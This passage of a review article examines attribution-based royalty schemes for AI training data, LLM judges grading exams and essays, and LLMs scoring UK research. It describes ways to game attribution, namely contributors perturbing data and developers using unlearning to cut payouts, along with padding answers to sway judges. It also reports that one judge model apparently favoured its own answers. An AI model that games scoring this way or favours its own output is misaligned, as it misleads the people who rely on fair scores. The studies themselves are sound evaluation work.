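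| EK-FAC | The finished model, with full gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TRAK and LoGra were not in this comparison, but they also compress gradients, as TrackStar does. MAGIC is almost perfect, but it works backwards through the entire training run, so the developer has to save the run's intermediate states in a suitable form. Someone who has only the finished model can't use MAGIC to trace the original training.

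GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and retraining a leading commercial model hundreds of times is not feasible. *LoRIF* therefore uses a check that needs less computation for large models, which is whether a little more training on the top-scoring examples makes the output more likely. Almost all the methods that did well on this check also did well on the retraining test, but the two could be compared only on models small enough to retrain.

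A high score on the retraining test wouldn't settle who deserves the money either. Quirke and colleagues explain that these methods estimate leave-one-out effects and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects. So two songs from which the model learned the same chord sequence may both score near zero, like Anna and Ben when either would have sufficed. Like Shapley values, the scores lose information about joint effects, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Redundant material also makes the scores less accurate, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), and popular music and news contain a lot of it.

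### Schemes for music and publishing

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a collective licence for AI companies in 2025. STIM splits the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, and divides the payment for generated music according to which works influenced it. Where attribution to specific works isn't reliable enough, STIM divides that second payment according to how the AI service used the works in training. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and at first requires monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology.

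The AI company must hire an approved attribution provider. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the provider must report which recordings and compositions influenced the generated music, and how much. STIM's preferred provider is a startup called Sureel, and the first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company that lets fans make covers and AI-generated songs. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes the launch as a stress test with two startups and a deliberately limited repertoire. Since June 2026, STIM's members have had to approve each work before it can be included in a future AI licence (STIM, 2026).

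Sureel's software must run while the developer trains the model, according to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*. It learns a set of numbers that later help determine each work's percentage of influence on a song. The licence therefore can't help musicians collect from companies such as Suno and Udio for models they trained without Sureel. When the article appeared, the licence had produced no payments to report. On an early version of its website, which dealt with images, Sureel explained that its most precise option required the whole training history, including all parameters, gradients and losses. It also offered a second option that needed much less access to the model.

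It is less clear what the percentages are supposed to match. Sureel has described its image method as tuned to human perception. Perceived similarity differs from influence, because two songs can sound alike even if the model learned from only one of them or from neither. A listening test would measure how well a method finds similar songs, while a retraining test would measure how well it finds the songs the model actually used.

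CISAC's announcement promised "neutral, third-party" attribution, but in June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) agreed to buy Sureel. Warner owns a large catalogue of recordings and songs, so it has an interest in how attribution divides royalties. It says Sureel will continue as a standalone platform. That may be true, but songwriters outside Warner now have a good reason to ask for an independent audit.

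In July 2026, the Canadian royalty society SOCAN chose Musical AI as an approved technology partner, though it is still exploring how to use the technology. According to SOCAN (2026), Musical AI assesses influence on recordings and on compositions separately. This matters because a song's writer and the owner of its recording are often different people, and a generated track might borrow a singer's sound without borrowing the tune. Musical AI has claimed it can pay rightsholders "accurately and consistently", but it also planned to spend part of a later $4.5 million investment on refining its attribution, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Musical AI raises $4.5m to scale AI attribution tech*.

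Other firms avoid measuring influence. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide split the money by how much each rightsholder contributed to the training data, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*.

ProRata, a company that answers readers' questions using articles from licensed publications, measures each source's share of an answer. Its founder, Bill Gross, described the method to Gelfand in *How Bill Gross is Ensuring Creators Get Their Fair Share*. A language model calculates the shares by breaking the answer into separate claims and looking for each claim in the source articles. ProRata keeps half its revenue and divides the rest among the publishers in proportion to their shares. If an advertiser pays $5 for a click beside an answer drawn equally from *Time* and *The Atlantic*, each gets $1.25.

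According to the product's website, Gist, ProRata never trains models on the publishers' articles. The shares therefore reflect which articles supplied an answer, not whose writing was used to train the underlying model. The payments go to publishers, which may or may not pass them on to the journalists.

Gross gave an example of a monthly statement in which a publisher contributed to 7,422 of about 42 million answers, supplying an average of 23 percent of each. That is equivalent to about 1,700 whole answers. If every answer earned the same, the publisher would get about $40 of every million dollars set aside for publishers.

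None of the announcements from STIM, SOCAN, Warner or ProRata gives an error rate, but *DataDignity* (2026) gives some idea of the difficulty. It tested ways to identify the documents behind answers from nine language models. The best method ranked the right document in its top ten 77 percent of the time for ordinary queries and 44 percent when the wording was disguised. ProRata's task should be easier because its software selects the articles before it writes the answer. But when many publishers report the same fact, as with the war coverage that Mobius and colleagues studied, the credit may depend on whose article the search happened to pick.

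### How contributors can raise their share

A musician or author who knows that long gradients earn money can try to produce them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2024) tests this in a setting where a developer regularly retrains its model on mostly the same data plus some new contributions. The attacker makes small changes to genuine examples, queries the current model, and keeps the changes that make the model predict the example worse. These are slight changes to pixels in an image or substituted words in a text. The label or text to be predicted stays correct, so the example still looks like good data.

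The changes still work after the next round of training because a few altered examples barely affect a model trained on thousands of others. In the tests below, the attacker supplied less than 1 percent of the data, and the developer paid the contributors of the 100 highest-scoring examples for each test case.

| Data and attribution method | Honest share | Share after manipulation | Manipulation gain |
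|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, influence functions | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| Handwritten digits, TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| Small photographs, TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

Data Shapley was also vulnerable, with a gain of 1.9 in a test where the attacker supplied 2.5 percent of the data. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect in two of the three image tests that included them, and raised the share by about a third in the third test.

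Wang and colleagues tried a second attack, in which the attacker knows roughly what data the developer uses. The attacker trains imitations of the developer's model and alters the examples to increase their scores directly. The gains ranged from 2.1 to 4.6.

These were small models, and a music company's quality checks might catch some altered files. But the attack works because unusual examples tend to get higher scores, and that also affects honest people. An eccentric composer may earn more than one who writes in a common style, even if the company's customers mostly ask for the common style.

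### How developers can lower their bill

An AI company that pays outside authors by their influence on its output saves money when influence scores shift from those authors to material it can use for free. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., 2026), a Dartmouth College study, tested whether a company could cause this shift without breaking any rules. The study assumed that an independent auditor had the real training data and model, and that the company knew nothing about the auditor's method.

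The researchers trained NanoGPT, a very small language model that writes one character at a time, on the 20 most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free books. They treated 15 as books whose authors should be paid and five as free for the developer to use, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model continued 200 excerpts. At five points in each continuation, the auditor ranked all the training examples and divided the payment equally among the top 1,000.

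The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books, which shortened those books' gradients because the model now predicted them better. In the stronger versions, the developer also made the model partly forget the free books (called unlearning), which lengthened their gradients. Credit moved to the free books even though the model now relied more on the authors' books.

| Model | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next-token accuracy on authors' text | Output that a judge matched to the right book |
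|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 0.681 | 67% |
| More training on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 0.605 | 82% |
| The same, with weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 0.580 | 79% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 0.484 | 82% |

In the last case, the worst-hit author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent under TRAK. The authors would then get 60 cents under one attribution method and 26 cents under the other for the same model. Keating and colleagues also trained a model on just two works, the *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*. After the manipulation, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share under TRAK had dropped from 45 cents to 10 cents.

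The evidence that the developer kept the value of the books is weaker. Next-token accuracy, here how often the model correctly predicts the next character in passages it hasn't seen, fell by more than a quarter in the version that cut payments most. Few companies would accept that loss to save on royalties. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the continuations by naming the book each one sounded like. A model trained on the books could do well on that test by memorising character names and favourite phrases, even if its writing got worse. Keating and colleagues themselves suspect that extra training on the authors' books made the model fit them too closely. A company might more plausibly choose the mildest version, but it saved only 5 to 7 cents on the dollar.

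NanoGPT also has about 11 million parameters, while commercial models have billions, so the effects may not be the same size in commercial models. Keating and colleagues don't claim that every attribution scheme has this weakness, and they leave defences to later work. An obvious defence to try is rescaling all gradients to the same length, so that poorly learned text loses its advantage.

A payment rule can also remove the developer's motive to shift credit. ProRata owes publishers half its revenue however it divides the credit, so it saves no money by moving credit from one publisher to another. The developer in the Dartmouth study gained only because the same dollar was split between the authors' books and free books.

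### Flat payments per work

The simplest alternative is to pay the same amount for every work. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before legal fees. A later version of *Computational Copyright* describes this as reportedly the largest copyright payout in US history. The payment settled a claim over the pirated copies, not over the books' influence on AI output. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission.

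A flat payment per work depends only on the list of works, so the developer can't change it by altering the model afterwards. In the Dartmouth experiment, equal payments per book would have given the authors 75 cents of every dollar, since they owned 15 of the 20 books. Payments based on TRAK would have given them nearly the same share for the original model, but only 26 cents after the strongest manipulation.

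Paying authors by noisy influence scores can misjudge individuals even more than paying everyone the same. Suppose the scores have the same average and spread as authors' true influence and correlate with it at r. Paying by score then gives an average squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance of true influence, while equal payments give an error equal to that variance. The scores therefore do better only if r is above 0.5, and only MAGIC exceeded that level in the GPT-2 comparison. If r were 0.2, the best mixture would be 80 percent flat payment and 20 percent payment by score, and its squared error would be only 4 percent lower than that of flat payment alone.

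This is a rough guide, because the GPT-2 figures measure how groups of examples affect single outputs. Over a year's worth of generated songs, random errors would mostly cancel out, so attribution might be much more accurate than these figures suggest. Errors caused by redundancy or large gradients would remain, because they favour the same people every time.

Flat payments also distort incentives. If a licence pays the same amount for every work, a composer of twelve three-minute songs gets twelve times as much as the composer of one 36-minute symphony, which rewards people for dividing their music into shorter pieces or producing more of it. If joining is voluntary, the authors whose work matters most have the strongest reason to stay out, because they would be paid only the average.

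## Language models grading essays and examination answers

An exam answer usually has one author, so the grader only has to judge how good it is, not divide the credit for it. Schools and testing companies have tried for decades to automate grading, at first with programs that measured features such as essay length and sentence complexity. A language model can instead follow the written marking instructions given to human examiners.

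### How a model marks an answer

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the task, the marking instructions and the answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for a judge that marks German law exams. The model must act as a strict but fair examiner, and it receives the case, a reference solution and the student's answer. The rubric, or marking scheme, has ten criteria worth 100 points in total, and students need 50 to pass. The right result earns up to 20 points, while legal knowledge and applying the law to the facts earn up to 15 each. Structure, language and correct citation together count for only 10. The model must accept defensible alternatives to the reference solution, penalise each mistake only once, and give nothing for buzzwords. It writes a short justification for every score, adds up the points and converts them to the German scale of 0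 to 18.

This is analytic scoring, with a separate mark for each criterion. In holistic scoring, the model gives one overall mark.

A third option is to show the model two answers and ask which is better. A model that marks every answer ten points too low will still pick the same winner, so paired comparison doesn't need a shared scale. However, it ranks answers without scoring them, and the result can depend on which answer the model reads first.

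The model's marks may be systematically too high or too low, whichever format an examiner chooses. Calibration means having people mark a sample of the same scripts and adjusting the model's marks according to how they differ from the human ones.

### An audit of 21 judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 paired judgments from 21 models made by nine companies, using three test sets. AI models wrote all the answers in MT-Bench and JudgeBench, while RewardBench also includes human-written solutions to mathematics and programming problems. None of the sets consists of students' essays or exam answers, so the audit does not show how well the 21 models would grade them.

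| Test set | Pairs | What the judge had to match | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer experts preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer was objectively correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer the test's makers had marked as better | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

Chance agreement can't fully explain the large gap between percentage agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, because the verdict can be the first answer, the second or a tie. The judge with the highest kappa agreed with the experts 84.9 percent of the time. With chance agreement at one third, its kappa would be about 0.77, but they report 0.51.

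The two figures probably differ because they cover different pairs. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, though the paper doesn't state this. If it does, a kappa of 0.51 with chance agreement of one third implies that the judge agreed with the experts on about 67 percent of all pairs, and ties account for roughly half of the 34-point gap. Ties matter for grading because a judge that can't recognise equally good work will give different marks to people who deserve the same mark.

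Position bias varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured one position by 0.2 percentage points, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69 percent of the time. Judges were often less consistent on harder questions. For example, swapping the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8 percent of the MT-Bench pairs and 25 percent of the JudgeBench pairs. An examiner can detect this by having the model judge the answers in both orders, and can treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

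The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was tiny, at most about 0.01 for every judge, although Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of instructions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, got a less reassuring result when they added harmless padding to answers from a test set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. On their measure, length bias was 0.55 for the smallest of their eight judges and about 0.13 for the better ones. The two sets of results aren't comparable, because the audit looked at ordinary differences in length and the other test looked at how padding affected verdicts. The padding test is more relevant to whether students could game the grader.

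The choice of test set also changed which judge looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three test sets. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that small differences change the order. But matching people's preferences and recognising a correct answer are also different skills, so a school can't safely choose a grader from a general ranking. The audit switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, and judges that reason before answering might do better.

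### German law answers written by people

Law examiners disagree a lot. In a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld, which Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on the 18-point scale.

Nagl and colleagues tested their judge on 45 answers to 15 new cases. People wrote 15 of the answers unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers marked each answer without knowing where it came from. On the 30 answers that people wrote, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on the 100-point scale. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer typically differed by 23.9 points.

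So the study detected no difference in strictness between the judge and the reviewers. The near-perfect match is partly luck. The difference between the judge's mark and the reviewers' average had a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so with 30 answers, the average difference is uncertain by about five points either way. When the same model marked the answers three more times, its average marks were 0.9, 0.7 and 3.5 points below the reviewers'.

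A matching average is also very weak evidence that any one candidate was graded accurately, because a judge that gives one person 20 points too many and another 20 too few still matches on average. Here the judge typically missed the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, or 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. Its kappa with the reviewers was 0.60 on whether an answer should pass.

Some of that error comes from the reviewers. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a spread of 23.9 points among three marks implies a standard deviation of about 14 points for one reviewer and 8 for the average of three. Removing the reviewers' share from the 13.4 points leaves about 11 for the judge. By this rough estimate, the judge came a little closer than a single reviewer would to the mark a large panel would give.

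A more formal test leaves out one reviewer at a time and compares whether the judge or that reviewer comes closer to the others, with a small allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. GPT-5.4-mini passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers and against none on machine-written ones. Each reviewer had marked only 14 to 21 human-written answers and 7 to 11 machine-written ones, so Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established. They also say they have not validated the judge for grading students.

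### What the rubric and the prompt change

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five freely available models mark about 39,700 human-scored essays from three collections. One kind of prompt named only the criteria and the scale, and the other described in detail what each score requires. The researchers measured agreement with the human scores using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

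The detailed descriptions helped when the model gave one overall mark. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, weighted kappa on 24,728 American school essays rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and the average mark went from 0.39 points too low to 0.05 too low on a six-point scale. But on essays by English learners, where the model had to score six criteria, the detailed descriptions lowered average agreement from 0.32 to 0.24. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another, though they didn't test this.

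The models marked language especially harshly. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked the learners' grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale, but their cohesion (how well the parts of the text connect) only 0.12 too low. The prompt did not mention the writers' ages or that they were learners, so the model may have graded them by the standard for native speakers. The larger, 405-billion-parameter version of Llama agreed with people less than the 70-billion-parameter version did in most comparisons.

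Longer essays tended to get higher marks from both people and the model. On the American essays, length correlated with the human scores at 0.71 and with the model's at 0.47. On the learners' essays, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human scores (0.18). Neither pattern proves bias, because students with more to say may have written better essays.

The model's marks also varied less than human graders' marks on nearly every criterion. This narrower range hurts the best writers and helps the weakest, even if the average mark is right.

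### First-language effects

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) covers the most languages of these studies. It used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants, with 1,100 essays by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed scored them with Gemma 3, a freely available Google model, after training it further on 480 human-marked essays about two other topics. The public data include only the band of the examiners' score (low, medium or high), so Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

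The model's band matched the examiners' for 77.8 percent of the essays and was off by two bands for only two essays. The model performed about equally well on all eight essay topics, none of which had appeared in its training essays.

Within each of the examiners' bands, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a scale of 0 to 5. Among essays that the examiners had placed in the high band, the model moved 48 percent of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, compared with 14 percent of those by German speakers. In the low band, it moved up 52 percent of the essays by speakers of European languages, compared with 34 percent of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

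This is almost invisible in the overall accuracy figures. The model agreed with the examiners on 79.1 percent of the Japanese speakers' essays and 76.5 percent of the German speakers'. Its low scores for Japanese speakers made it more accurate on their weak essays and less accurate on their strong ones.

Gayed could not determine whether the gap is bias. The examiners put 61 percent of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17 percent of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays may also be better within each band. Fitting a bell curve to each region's distribution across the three bands suggests a real difference in quality of about 0.1 points in the medium band, well below the 0.33 that Gayed measured. Errors in the examiners' bands could explain some of the rest. If an examiner marks a good essay too harshly, it ends up in too low a band, and a group with more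 good essays will have more such cases.

The make-up of the 480 training essays does not seem to be the cause. Chinese speakers wrote more of them than any other group, yet the model scored Chinese speakers' test essays below average for their band. Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a different model, GPT-3.5, overrated German speakers more than the Chinese, French and Spanish speakers. Settling the question would require the examiners' exact scores or a second human marking of the same essays.

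### Do models prefer machine-written prose?

A student who writes without AI might lose marks if LLM judges prefer text that sounds like their own. Higher marks for machine-written answers aren't enough to show this preference, because those answers may be better. The law study allows a fairer comparison because people who didn't know the source of each answer marked the same answers. The table shows how far each LLM judge's average mark was above or below the human markers' average, in points out of 100.

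| Judge | Answers written by people, half with AI help | Machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Five of the six judges graded the machine-written answers more generously. There were only 15 such answers, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's difference is clearly too large to be chance. That model was also the steadiest in the audit of 21 judges, so success in that audit may not carry over to grading exams.

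A model may also favour its own writing. Nagl and colleagues consider any such effect small, because all six judges ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order. But GPT-5.4-mini may have favoured its own answers. It scored them 3.4 points above the average of the 12 systems, while the other five judges scored them 1.2 to 7.7 points below average. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no such favouritism. This evidence is weak because each system wrote only 15 answers.

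People can prefer machine-written essays too, depending on what the rubric rewards. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature marked six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four AI models. The machine-written essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100 and the pupils' 53.4.

| Criterion | Average lead of the machine-written essays, in points |
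|---|---|
| Spelling and other writing conventions | +4.72 |
| Suitable level of formality | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

The remaining eight criteria make up the rest of the gap. Spelling and formality alone account for 45 percent of it. All three readers gave every machine-written essay full marks for spelling. The pupils did better on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on those criteria. A rubric designer who wanted consistent marks might therefore be tempted to drop them.

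The rubric gave 50 of its 100 points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers drew on. Still, the machine-written essays would have led by about 10 points without the spelling and formality criteria. The readers had also helped design the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays were machine-written, and they guessed each essay's source while marking it. The study used two pupils' essays from each of three school levels, too few to show how pupils in general compare with AI models. But it does show that replacing the LLM judge with a person would not necessarily remove an advantage for polished, conventional prose.

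### Which corrections work

Subtracting a judge's average error from its scores takes little effort and helps when that error is large and consistent. Kucia and colleagues recommend this correction but did not test the corrected scores. Its effect can be estimated from the averages and spreads they report for Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt.

| Criterion | Average error, in points | Weighted kappa | Estimated kappa after correction |
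|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Punctuation and other conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Most of the disagreement about grammar came from uniform harshness, which can be corrected by adjusting every mark by the same amount. That correction wouldn't help with the content marks, which were right on average but wrong about individual essays. These essays came from a third collection, also by learners of English.

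Kucia and colleagues found that five human-marked essays were often sufficient to detect the harshness on grammar. Measuring an error well enough to correct it takes far more essays than detecting it. Their figures imply that with five essays, the estimate would be uncertain by about half a point either way on a five-point scale. Reducing that to a tenth of a point would take about 150 essays, which is a small number for a school system or testing company but a lot for a teacher with a class of thirty.

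Nagl and colleagues applied such a correction. The six judges' pass rates for the same machine-written law answers ranged from 58 to 88 percent before it and from 46 to 62 percent after it. Qwen's pass rate fell from 88 to 58 percent, close to most of the others, but Gemini's fell from 74 to 46 percent and became the lowest.

Running the same judge several times and averaging the results helps much less. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the smallest model picked the better answer in 46 percent of the tricky pairs with one vote and 48 percent with five, because it kept making the same mistakes. If errors correlate at 0.95, roughly the level for models in that family, five votes contain about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors. In the law study, the average of three GPT-5.4-mini runs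 was no closer to the reviewers' marks than the original single run.

Training a model on human-marked essays may help more. Gayed's trained version of Gemma 3 reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 on the TOEFL essays, while an earlier study by Mizumoto and Eguchi got 0.39 on the same essays using GPT-3 without such training. Gemma 3 is also much newer than GPT-3, so the difference can't all be attributed to training. The first-language gap remained after training.

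Applying the same correction to every mark doesn't change the gaps between groups. If an examiner calibrated Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-written law answers and subtracted 6.8 points from every mark, machine-written answers would still score about 11 points too high. Separate corrections for each first language would close the gap in the TOEFL scores, but they would be unfair if the groups' essays really differ in quality within each band. The human-marked sample therefore needs enough scripts from each group to show whether markers who don't know who wrote each script find the same difference.

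## Language models scoring academic research

Every few years, UK universities submit their best research to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). For REF2021, 1,120 experts, mostly senior professors, scored the submitted work in 34 fields. They judged its originality, significance and rigour on a scale from one star (nationally recognised) to four stars (world leading). At least two experts scored each article. The results were used to allocate about £14 billion of public research funding over seven years.

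The money goes to universities, and a REF score does not show which of an article's authors deserves the credit. But departments also have colleagues score each other's articles before choosing what to submit, and universities may use these reviews when they appoint or promote people. In both cases, the score is meant to reflect quality as experts judge it.

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has led most of the research on whether a language model could produce such scores. He is an author of every study with REF-style scores described below, so these studies are not independent of one another.

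### Testing against scores that no longer exist

In the usual test, researchers give a model the REF's instructions to its experts, almost word for word, along with an article's title and abstract, and ask for a score. They repeat the request in five separate sessions and average the scores. Then, for each field, they compute the rank correlation between these averages and the experts' scores.

The REF deleted the scores of individual articles and published only the share of each department's work at each level, so the researchers give every article its department's average score. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, give the example of a department with 90 percent of its articles at four stars and 10 percent at three. Every article in that department counts as 3.9, including the three-star ones.

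Using departmental averages in place of expert scores for individual articles usually lowers the correlation with a model's scores. Suppose differences between departments account for a tenth of the variation in article scores. A model that reproduced every expert score exactly would then correlate with the departmental averages at only about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The published correlations are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how well any of them scores articles.

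But using department averages in place of individual article scores can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A program that recognised each article's department and looked up its average would have a perfect correlation, yet it couldn't tell two articles from the same department apart. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) cites earlier tests showing that ChatGPT can rarely identify an article's department from its title and abstract. Its scores could still be influenced by a department's usual topics or writing style.

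### How well the rankings match

Early results varied widely by field. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024) sampled up to 200 articles per field and found correlations of 0.78 in psychology, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine.

Larger samples gave lower figures. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) compared three models on 104,187 articles. The mean correlation with departmental averages was 0.285 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.252 for its smaller version, 4o-mini, and 0.239 for Gemma 3, which Gayed used on the TOEFL essays. Gemma's correlations were positive in all 34 fields but below 0.3 in most. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.285 means that the model and the departmental averages agree on which of two articles is better about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

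The way the small samples were drawn may explain part of the drop. Thelwall notes that a similar test of Google's Gemini took most of its articles from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, which makes ranking easier. The 2024 samples may have been easier to rank for the same reason.

Correlations are much higher for the statements in which departments describe their research environment. The REF publishes scores for these statements, so researchers don't need a substitute. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o mini achieved correlations above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. In the one field also tested with the newer ChatGPT 5, the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.82. However, the statements describe whole departments, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that the themes a statement covers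 were associated with about 59 percent of the variation in experts' scores. Text alone may be a much better guide to these scores than to the quality of an article.

The most direct evidence on articles comes from Sheffield's own Information School. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) uses the school's private ratings of 58 articles by its staff. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then agreed on one of four levels. Three models scored each article 30 times. ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings, and Gemini's correlated more weakly.

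The article-by-article scores in their appendix show that the ranking works better between some levels than others. ChatGPT-4o, given the full text, ranked a three-star article above a two-star one in 81 percent of the possible pairs, counting ties as half. It ranked a four-star article above a three-star one in only about 55 to 60 percent. These figures are imprecise because there are so few articles, but the weaker result matters financially because Research England, which distributes the money in England, pays four times as much for four-star work as for three-star work.

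### Informative rankings from inaccurate scores

The scores are close to useless as grades. In the Sheffield test, ChatGPT-4o gave the same average score, 3.17, to an article the school had placed at the lowest level and one it had placed at the highest. Gemini scored each article 30 times from a PDF, and 95 percent of the 1,740 scores were 3.

ChatGPT did even worse on *impact case studies*, in which universities describe the benefits of their research outside academia. In *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT gave 99 percent of the complete case studies four stars all five times, although the REF average was 3.24. Because nearly all of them tied for first place, the scores could not even be used to rank them.

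Averaging repeated scores can improve a ranking of articles if the scores vary between runs. An average of 3.17 over 30 runs could come from 25 threes and five fours, and an average of 3.90 from three threes and 27 fours. A single run would not reliably separate these two articles, but the number of fours over 30 runs does. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that averaging works because it reveals how confident the model is. Averaging helped Gemma very little, because Gemma gave 95.7 percent of the articles the same score in all five runs.

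As with the law exams, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that a model makes every time. It helps here because it breaks ties, which would otherwise be common because the REF scale has only four steps and the models mostly use two of them. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts on 2,780 articles and found that averaging over differently worded prompts also breaks ties, as does telling the model that it may use fractions, which the human experts could not use.

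Thelwall and his co-authors therefore recommend using only an article's position in the ranking. A ranking within a field isn't affected by a model's general tendency to score too low, which varies by field. Gemma's scores averaged 0.14 stars below the experts' in history and 0.73 below in architecture. But a funder that pays for excellence needs to know how many articles in each field are excellent, and a ranking within the field can't show that.

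### Scoring an article from its abstract

ChatGPT did almost as well from titles and abstracts alone, putting third-level Sheffield articles above second-level ones in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 81 percent from the full text. Some earlier studies found that abstracts worked better than full text, but Langfeldt and colleagues doubt this and think the difference is minor.

They conclude that the model is guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the research. Its written reports support this view. In one report on an abstract, the model requested more detail about the sample and data coding, which the full article contained. The reports were also fluent but general, and repeated phrases from the REF's instructions. Human reviewers thought one study was useful mainly where it was carried out, while Gemini praised its "international excellence". Authors rarely write that their topic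 is unimportant, which may be why the models seldom gave low scores.

Equal accuracy from an abstract doesn't necessarily mean that the model is only guessing. An expert who saw just the abstracts might also rank the articles fairly well, because an abstract contains the main claims and other reviewers have usually checked them before publication. The model might also use the full text in ways that 58 articles are too few to detect. But a score based only on an abstract can't reflect anything the abstract leaves out, such as a serious error in the analysis. The model has to rely on what the authors say about the rigour of their work, and rigour is one of the three things the REF is supposed to assess.

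A model's guess can still be useful if the alternative is worse. Evaluators often rely on citation counts, but Thelwall (2026) points out in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* that these are no use for recent articles and directly reflect only one of the three criteria. ChatGPT's scores matched the departmental averages better than citations did in most fields. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest using a model to choose among articles that human reviewers rated equally, or to flag surprising ratings for a second reading. A bad guess does little harm in either case. It does far more harm in a promotion decision, where one person bears the whole error and there may be only a handful of articles to average over.

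### Favoured topics and styles

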